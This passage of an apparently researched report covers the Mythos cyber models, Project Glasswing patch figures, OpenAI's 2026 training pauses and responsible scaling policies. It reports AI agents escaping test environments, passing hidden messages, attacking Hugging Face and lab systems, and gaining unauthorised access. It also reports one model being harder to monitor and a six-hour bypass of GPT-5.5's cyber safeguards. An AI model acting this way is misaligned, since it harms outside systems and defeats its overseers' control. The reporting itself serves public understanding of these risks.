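| Simulated network attack, May | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Months ahead of trend, pointestimate | 0.75 | 1.36 |
| Months ahead of trend, Epoch AI | 7 | 2 to 3 |

The two analyses disagree mainly because they used different tests. By spring both models scored close to the maximum on many of the older tests, so those tests could not show which model was better. AISI had this problem with its six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth once AISI let it use more computation.

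Epoch AI was able to include newer, harder tests and results for the stronger version of Mythos Preview, so its estimate is probably closer to the truth. Its 90% range is still wide, from three to 13 months for Mythos Preview and from one to five for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 cost a quarter to a fifth as much as Mythos Preview for the same amount of text, pointestimate notes, so a user with a fixed budget could let it try for longer.

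A model's distance from the trend gives only a rough estimate of follower lag. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend in early April, a rival exactly on trend would match it in early November. If OpenAI stayed three months ahead of trend, it would match Mythos Preview in early August, after four months. According to AISI's first scores, OpenAI took only 16 days.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

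Epoch AI's seven-month figure mostly reflects skill at building exploits. It is much less certain that Mythos Preview was a big advance at finding vulnerabilities. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but defenders had also started spending far more to find them. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

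The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes two studies in which small open models reproduced most of the analyses Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. One study came from AISLE, which has its own AI system for finding bugs. Recognising a flaw in a piece of code is easier than searching a whole program for it, so the small models might not have been able to do the original work. Still, the studies suggest that the follower lag for finding flaws may have been close to zero.

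This helps Anthropic's case, because an attacker needs a working exploit, while a defender can repair a flaw without one. If Mythos Preview was unusually good at writing exploits and only somewhat better at finding flaws, withholding it kept the more dangerous skill from the public while leaving most defenders with decent tools. The selected defenders also benefited from its exploits, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and saves a lot of checking.

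### When open-weight models caught up

In July AISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model, did about as well on AISI's shorter hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, rated GLM-5.2's general abilities level with those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. So two to three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the strongest open-weight model was still well behind it.

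Its successor, GLM-5.3, came much closer. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported a five-month lag, close to Stamos's forecast of six months. But GLM-5.3 scores slightly below GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's cyber index, and so well behind Mythos Preview. On that index, no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview by October.

GLM-5.3 may still matter more than GPT-5.5 for defenders, because OpenAI can police how people use its model and GLM-5.3's developer can't. But AISI needed only six hours to develop a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request it tried. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

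### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic's progress report of May 22, *Project Glasswing* (2026), covers the first weeks. About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Companies like these can fix their own products and often do so without telling anyone, so outsiders do not know how many of the 10,000 remain.

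Progress on open-source software is easier to follow and much less encouraging. Anyone can read and use this software, but its maintainers are often volunteers. As of May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to maintainers and knew of 97 patches, according to company totals preserved in a message on a mailing list run by the security project Openwall (2026). By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches.

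The patched share had doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws still unpatched had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over those months, Anthropic reported an average of 21 vulnerabilities a day and maintainers patched three. In May Anthropic had expected many more patches soon, because the usual 90-day repair period had barely begun. But of the flaws reported by May 22, six in ten still had no known patch more than five months later, even if all 629 patches were for that group. The true figure may be somewhat better, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, but a patch protects only the people who install it.

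There are too few people to check and patch the bugs that the models find. Serious bugs took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic also fell behind in checking the findings. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that by October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities and had checked only about 6,000 by hand. Anthropic now lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves, and it has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that asked for everything.

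Some maintainers get little from Anthropic's security reports. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the example of Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Anthropic sent his project 45 reports. Nineteen of the first 34 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor, and the rest still needed a verdict. Curl is an extreme case because people and other AI tools had already searched its code thoroughly.

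The security company VulnCheck judges the whole project more harshly. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German review of the dispute, traces the difference to two ways of counting. The 217 are the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which Anthropic knows maintainers have released a patch. The larger number is the better measure of what defenders achieved. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its article by advertising its products.

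Patrick Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's analysis, also found that attackers had used two of the 442 vulnerabilities in the public catalogue that he could credit to Anthropic. He takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But a successful head start would produce much the same result, because its purpose is to get flaws repaired before attackers find them.

Garrity's figures on duplicates are more worrying. Anthropic's ledger had two entries marked as duplicates in September and more than 1,600 by November. Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waited, the more likely someone else was to find the flaw and fix it first. Some of the duplicates may be flaws that Anthropic's models found twice. But if defenders found many of them independently, attackers with similar tools could be finding the unpatched flaws too.

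Some of the repair work did not need the withheld model. In three weeks that spring, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. The businesses could move faster because they were fixing their own code. Anthropic says, plausibly, that Glasswing prompted many organisations to start such work. If so, part of the benefit came from the announcement itself. Defenders would have had that part even if Anthropic had released the model to everyone, though attackers would then have had the model too.

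### Fable 5 and the US government's order

The American government had tried to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A judge had blocked the designation while the case continued. Anthropic still briefed senior officials about Mythos Preview before the announcement and offered to help them evaluate it, but Platformer found it unclear whether they would accept the offer. In Britain, AISI tested the model and joined the National Cyber Security Centre in publishing advice for defenders.

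In early June Anthropic expanded Glasswing from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected defenders. Both use the same underlying model, which Epoch AI considers modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview. In Fable 5, separate AI systems check for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model, Opus 4.8.

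On May 22 Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a model like this. Fable 5 came out 18 days later. The safeguards were ready this quickly partly because Anthropic chose to block too much at first and refine the filters later, as it acknowledged at the release. It had also offered outsiders rewards for finding a general way around the filters, and they had found none in more than 1,000 hours. However, AISI had made progress towards one in a short test.

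The public waited 63 days for most of a Mythos-class model's abilities, while Anthropic kept the hacking abilities restricted. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models.

On June 12, three days after the release, Anthropic cut off every customer's access to both new models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the US government had used its export control powers to order the company to suspend access for foreign nationals. The order imposed a stricter limit than Anthropic had thought necessary, on a model that already blocked hacking requests. But it covered only Anthropic's two models, so customers who lost access could turn to a competitor. Anthropic later restored access to both models.

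### Whether withholding was marketing

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising how powerful the model is. Platformer noted that critics often treat such warnings as a strange form of marketing, and Garrity wondered whether Glasswing was an example. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the discoveries but found something "fishy" about how few had been patched. Schneier also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details.

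The Decoder raised another possibility, that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone. Some evidence supports this. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much to use as Fable 5, and Anthropic limited subscribers' use of even Fable 5 because it was unsure it could meet demand. A shortage of computing power could well have slowed the release, but it does not explain why Fable 5 blocks questions about hacking, which take no more computing power to answer than other hard questions.

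Anthropic has a partial answer to Schneier's complaint. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the details of the finding. Nobody can work out the details from the code, but changing them would produce a different code, so anyone can check for a match once Anthropic publishes the flaw. This prevents the company from inventing discoveries afterwards, but it does not show that the flaws were serious. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical severity, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

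The strongest evidence that the model was more than hype comes from outside Anthropic. AISI watched it complete attacks that no earlier model had completed. Epoch AI, which set out to test the sceptics' case, concluded that the model's abilities would probably lead to more successful cyberattacks if everyone had them and software makers did not patch much faster. Praise from Mozilla and Cloudflare deserves a little less weight, because they were using the model through Anthropic's programme.

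None of this establishes why Anthropic withheld the model. In April 2026, safety, publicity and a shortage of chips were all reasons to withhold it, so the decision is weak evidence of what the company would do if caution hurt its business. Its decision to withhold Claude in 2022 is better evidence of sincerity, because it brought Anthropic little publicity at the time and left OpenAI free to introduce the public to chatbots.

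## OpenAI's training pause of August 2026

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview but kept training better models. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI went further and stopped some of its training, although its rivals were free to continue.

During a cybersecurity test in July, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that 700 of them took part in the attack.

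### What OpenAI stopped

On August 18 OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Much of the work on Astra, its next major model, also had to wait until engineers moved it to more secure systems.

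Reinforcement learning is the trial-and-error training that OpenAI had used for o1. OpenAI considered it one of the riskiest kinds of work because a highly capable model may have access to tools, sensitive systems and networks during this training. The announcement did not mention halting pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text.

OpenAI announced the two-week pause after it had ended. On July 20, after discovering that agents had also broken into its own research systems, OpenAI shut down a service that training relied on, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). On July 30, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioning a pause. So the "August" pause probably took place mostly in July.

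| What OpenAI restricted | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Around July 20 | After two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Not published | August 28 |
| Astra work that did not meet new security rules | August 7 | In stages, as teams moved it to safer systems |

### The Critical threshold

The restrictions of August 7 came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy it first published in December 2023. The framework sets levels of dangerous capability and says what OpenAI must do when a model reaches them. In cybersecurity, a model counts as "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out:

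- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Its earlier models had reached only High, the level below. OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at that point while it worked out safeguards (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

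By September 1 OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one test in which the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a web page.

OpenAI released Astra two days later but limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The framework allows OpenAI to release a Critical model if it judges that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

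### What continued, and what the pause cost

Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued throughout the pause. According to OpenAI's figures, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% in the week after August 7, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decrease.

These percentages imply that for every 100 chips used for Astra before the restrictions, about 290 were used for other models. Afterwards Astra had about 41 and the others about 343, so the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers had mostly switched to models the new rules did not cover. OpenAI also concludes that computing power will naturally flow to other uses when new controls restrict one.

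The earlier two-week pause seems to have had more effect. OpenAI says the shutdown of July 20 sharply reduced computing for reinforcement learning, but gives no figure. Most of the Astra experiments that ran before August 7 tested the new security and safety measures. Even so, experiments per active researcher reached a record in August. OpenAI had more computing power than before and its researchers were using AI agents heavily, so the pause may still have slowed research, but it clearly did not stop it.

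OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a total. Experts told Forlini in early August that the computing needed to investigate the hack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is a small sum for a company that lost $12.3 billion on its operations in the second quarter. The delay probably cost more, because expensive chips and researchers could not do the work OpenAI had planned for them.

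OpenAI estimates that continuous monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored, or about 20 extra chips for every 100 running a supervised model. The system looks for signs of trouble inside the model as it produces each piece of text, then passes suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. Short, local pauses are now part of OpenAI's normal procedure. It expects staff to pause an activity if they receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary and cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

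### What the rivals did

Anthropic seemed to take the opposite approach. On August 14, four days before OpenAI's announcement, it published a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the report's safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was using an unreleased model, apparently stronger than Mythos 5, for coding and other internal work. An AI analyst told Axios that if Anthropic alone did not pause, it would most likely be first to reach artificial general intelligence.

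But Anthropic had slowed down too. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning in its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Most of this training had resumed by then, but some environments still needed a manual review. In April, Anthropic had also frozen changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them, and it found problems in more than 10% of the environments.

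Anthropic's pause may have lasted longer than OpenAI's two weeks, although the two companies stopped different things and neither has published enough to compare them. Anthropic could consistently say that its safeguards made a general pause unnecessary while halting the riskiest part of its training. The episode is therefore poor evidence of what happens when one laboratory stops and its closest rival races ahead, because Anthropic also stopped some of its training.

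The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 noted on August 27 that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had released a new frontier model for nearly two months (*OpenAI 的中场战事*, 2026). In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the situation to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. Siegler says the comparison is imperfect because no formal agreement required any company to slow down. Staff at several laboratories had signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, which called for a coordinated slowdown, but it did not bind their employers.

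Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was less worried about speed and argued that the real danger was a few companies controlling AI, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026). Meta, Google and Anthropic announced updates to their leading models the week OpenAI released Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did not arrive until September 30. In China, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was still slightly behind OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 in hacking.

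So no rival took a clear lead during the pause. This is weak evidence of how rivals reacted, because a large model takes weeks or months to train and test. Companies must have begun most of the models they released in September before they heard that OpenAI had stopped anything. A rival that saw an opportunity in July would more likely have ordered chips or brought forward a training run, and outsiders would not have seen either.

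### Whether OpenAI lost ground

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, first to selected organisations. Its training run was OpenAI's largest so far and used more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach* on OpenAI's website, called Astra the world's most intelligent model and state of the art in fields including software engineering. In independent results, however, Astra trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

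On general measures, OpenAI was about where it had been before the pause, as it was level with Anthropic on the Epoch Capabilities Index both in June and in the autumn. Its unreleased work was also advancing. Five days after Astra's release, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful internal model had proved a result that settled one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems, as Axios reported.

These comparisons could miss a real loss, because OpenAI might have been ahead instead of level without the pause. It has not published the release date it originally planned for Astra. According to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, Altman said in August that the next model was still due soon but that the pause would affect later releases. The run that restarted on August 28 was for future versions of Astra, so any loss should show up in those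 versions. GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the two leading models in November, which suggests that the loss was small, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the model would have come out in October without the pause.

OpenAI's weaker commercial position is no evidence either way. Its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic, but that quarter ended before the Hugging Face attack. Altman told *TIME* that OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be in its products and pre-training research.

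OpenAI tested Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face attack, and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to reach these targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI credits Astra's better behaviour to several long-running research efforts, so the pause may not have contributed much. The company also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight.

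### The pauses that followed

On September 25 OpenAI paused training on its latest models again. Five days earlier, an agent doing a search task had exploited a gap in the network restrictions to contact a public chatbot outside its test environment. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says the pause also covered evaluations and other internal work in which the models used tools. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services were unaffected.

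The first pause had at least improved OpenAI's monitoring. In July, the company's agents had been using a message board that it did not know about. In September, its monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The monitoring did not prevent the escape, but it gave OpenAI a chance to respond quickly.

The second pause may also have been more expensive, because OpenAI said it would abandon the affected training run and start a new one with more safety training. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed. President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so OpenAI could not expect the government to make its competitors pause too.

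Anthropic later chose a different kind of restraint. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

### Two readings of the August pause

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the August pause a positive sign and a possible guide for other laboratories. In her view, pacing means giving a company as long as it needs to meet reasonable safety standards. OpenAI delayed valuable work and improved its monitoring, then released one of the best models in the world a few weeks later. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, said that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, the pause may have protected the company's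 position even though it delayed its work.

The sceptical reading is that OpenAI paused too little for anyone to learn much about unilateral restraint. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, said that keeping humans in charge would take more than a "unilateral temporary pause", according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. A two-week pause is less than a third of the seven weeks that a model typically leads the Epoch index. Even if OpenAI's largest run had been on hold since July 20, it lost only 39 days.

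The sceptics have the better case on what the episode proves. It shows only that a leading laboratory can stop some training for a few weeks when it has other models to work on and its closest rival is also slowing down. A six-month halt to all frontier training, with Anthropic and Google continuing at full speed, would be a very different test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters it was important to start building tools to coordinate pacing across laboratories and countries, and did not present the pause as a substitute for a wider agreement.

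Such tools would need a way to check what a company has stopped. 刘 reports that some Chinese internet users suspected the pause was marketing, while others wondered whether labs would start citing safety whenever a training run went badly. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, and the attack on Hugging Face gave it a good reason to stop. But nearly everything known about the pause, including the dates and the chip figures, comes from OpenAI.

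## Responsible scaling commitments, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI restricted its work on Astra in August 2026 partly because it had promised to stop if a model might be too dangerous. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind three years earlier, when it had fewer close rivals and weaker models. It has revised the promise repeatedly, most drastically in February 2026.

### The if-then promise of 2023

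Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, consisted of if-then rules, with no set date for a pause and no limit on speed. If a model could do something dangerous, such as give serious help to a person making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have certain safeguards in place. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company had to stop until they were.

Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Existing models needed ASL-2, while more dangerous ones would need ASL-3, with better protection against misuse and theft of the model weights.

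A rule like this is attractive because people who disagree about whether dangerous AI is two years away or twenty can still agree on what a company should do when it arrives. The rule doesn't restrict the company until then, and it gives the company's engineers a reason to build the safeguards early, since their colleagues can't go ahead without them.

The policy also depends on good tests. Anthropic had to test its models at least every three months and leave a sixfold safety margin, so that a warning would come before the dangerous capability. After a year it admitted to several lapses, including finishing one round of tests three days late and not designing the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. The company considered the risk from these lapses minimal, and they do look minor. But it also concluded that nobody yet knew how to calculate such a margin with confidence, which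 is a bigger problem for a policy built on thresholds.

The promise applied to Anthropic alone. It had to keep the risks of its own models acceptable whatever other developers did, with one exception from October 2024. The policy then let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would be adding little to the total risk. Anthropic would have had to say so publicly and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) slightly overstates the earlier promise by saying it applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

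### How the rules loosened before the rewrite

In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the old schedule had forced its teams to put frequency ahead of quality in testing. It also stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before building models that reached the level below.

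The change of May 14, 2025 looks worse. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting model weights against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. The change had some justification, since Anthropic expected most of the danger from this class of model to come from ordinary users who got around the safeguards, and little to come from theft by employees. But because Anthropic narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it, the company will struggle to persuade outsiders that the timing was a coincidence.

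Some of the changes made the policy stricter or at least more honest. Since 2024, the policy had required Anthropic to make the case that a model was well below a threshold, and passing a fixed list of tests was not enough. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

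### The rewrite of February 2026

Two weeks later, on February 24, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the entire industry should do. Most of the stricter demands are now in the second group, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The difference between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it plans to do itself is largest for AI that could automate AI research. It recommends that a developer of such a system make a strong argument that nobody, including the most capable governments, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. The developer should also show that its own employees, including the chief executive, can't misuse the model. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, keep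 and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour, and publish the results. These measures are useful, but Anthropic could take all of them and still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

Anthropic now uses two kinds of document for much of what its fixed safeguards used to do. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists its safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, describes the dangers of its models and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify those dangers.

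The policy also covers cases where Anthropic goes ahead with something dangerous because others are doing it anyway. To use that argument, Anthropic must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to get the industry regulated. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to keep the company to its mission. This exception was once a side provision and is now an ordinary part of the procedure, with more supervision than before.

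### When a lone pause could make things worse

Anthropic says it rewrote the policy because of a collective action problem. The public cares about the total risk from all developers, so one company could make its own models perfectly safe and still leave the world in nearly as much danger. A pause by one company could even increase the danger if, as Anthropic fears, the least careful developers then set the pace.

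Suppose, for illustration, that four developers each independently have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. If one developer pauses and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3%. The pause increases the total risk only if it raises the individual risk of the other three above about 6.6%.

Now suppose the developer that stops was much safer than the rest, with a risk of only 1%. Its pause removes very little danger, and the risk from each of the other three need only rise from 5% to a little over 5.3% for the world to end up worse off. Anthropic's argument is therefore much stronger for a company that is unusually careful. But a company that overestimates how careful it is can mistakenly use the same argument to justify continuing.

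It is uncertain whether rivals would become more dangerous. They might cut corners to take the leader's place, or relax because there is less competition. They might also copy the leader's caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), hopes rivals will copy the company's other practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies often become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

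Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad bargain because Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and because he considers even its best practices badly inadequate. Amodei concedes that a company can also set an example from second place. If so, losing the lead would reduce Anthropic's influence but not eliminate it.

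When Anthropic rewrote the policy, it said the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It was preparing for a problem it expected, and had not yet had to choose between keeping its promise and keeping its competitive position.

### The promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) retains a few commitments to delay in an appendix. The policy took effect on July 8 and was still the current version when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2.

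| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall safety, and to delay until it can |
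| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first promise is the closest to the one of 2023, but it now lapses if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model in January, expects its nearest rival to need a year to match it, and needs eight months to make the model safe. It has promised to wait. If it learns in April that the rival will be ready in June, it may no longer believe that its lead is significant, and the promise would then lapse with four or five months of safety work still to do. Credible news of the rival's progress would be enough, even if the rival had released nothing.

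The second promise can stop applying because of a single careless company. If five competitors have excellent safeguards and a sixth has a comparable model with poor ones, Anthropic no longer has to delay to match the five.

Neither promise to delay applies when a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic says it expects. The policy does not define "significant lead" or "soon", and Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. The first two promises require clear or strong evidence, so they do not bind the company when the evidence is uncertain.

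In April 2026 Anthropic added a statement that the appendix does not prevent it from pausing in other circumstances, and it says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. A company that has promised nothing is also free to pause.

### Whether Anthropic's models have crossed the line

The two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has dramatically accelerated, probably because AI is doing the research.

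Anthropic uses "dramatic" to mean a doubling of the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two normally would. In its example, computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years produce a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so the doubled rate is 81-fold a year, not 18-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably not be enough to double the rate of progress.

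Anthropic has adjusted this definition twice since February. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI was greatly speeding up research but overall progress stayed steady because other sources of progress were slowing down. The change fits Anthropic's aim of detecting runaway acceleration, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic admits that it has had trouble turning the idea into a test.

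In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on September 1 with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company judged that the new model's effect on its research was in line with existing trends. That judgment soon came under pressure:

- On November 5 an outside evaluator published METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
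- The same day, AP (2026) reported on an independent analysis which found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.
- Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that it already had. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

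Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish article written with AI, reports that the wording in the share offering had changed to "has met" by November 10. The article attributes this claim to another organisation, and it deserves little weight unless the filing itself confirms it. The same article relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy just before its stock market debut.

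Outsiders can't check whether the condition in Anthropic's promise has come true. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, and the evaluators were free to publish their main conclusions about risk.

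Even if it has, Anthropic probably doesn't have to delay under the first promise. It shared first place with OpenAI on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October, and Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has begun to speed up its own development across the industry. Anthropic could therefore hardly have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses

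Other companies have written exceptions into their commitments for the same situation. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which it was rewriting by the summer of 2026, OpenAI said it might reduce its safeguards if it could confirm that another developer had released a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. Any reduction must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must announce it publicly, and its safeguards must stay stronger than the other developer's.

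Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as it stood in 2025, was vaguer. Google wrote that its measures might protect society only if all relevant developers provided similar protection, and that its decision to adopt them might depend on whether others did.

OpenAI's 2025 text requires the company to keep its safeguards unless listed conditions are met, whereas Anthropic's appendix requires a delay only if listed conditions are met. When it is unclear whether the conditions are met, OpenAI's text still requires the safeguards, but Anthropic's does not require a delay. Google's clause is the easiest to satisfy, because it doesn't specify how much a competitor has to neglect before Google may do less. Anthropic began with the firmest promise, but on paper its promise is now looser than OpenAI's was in 2025, although Anthropic publishes more about how it reaches its decisions.

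### A broken promise or an honest one

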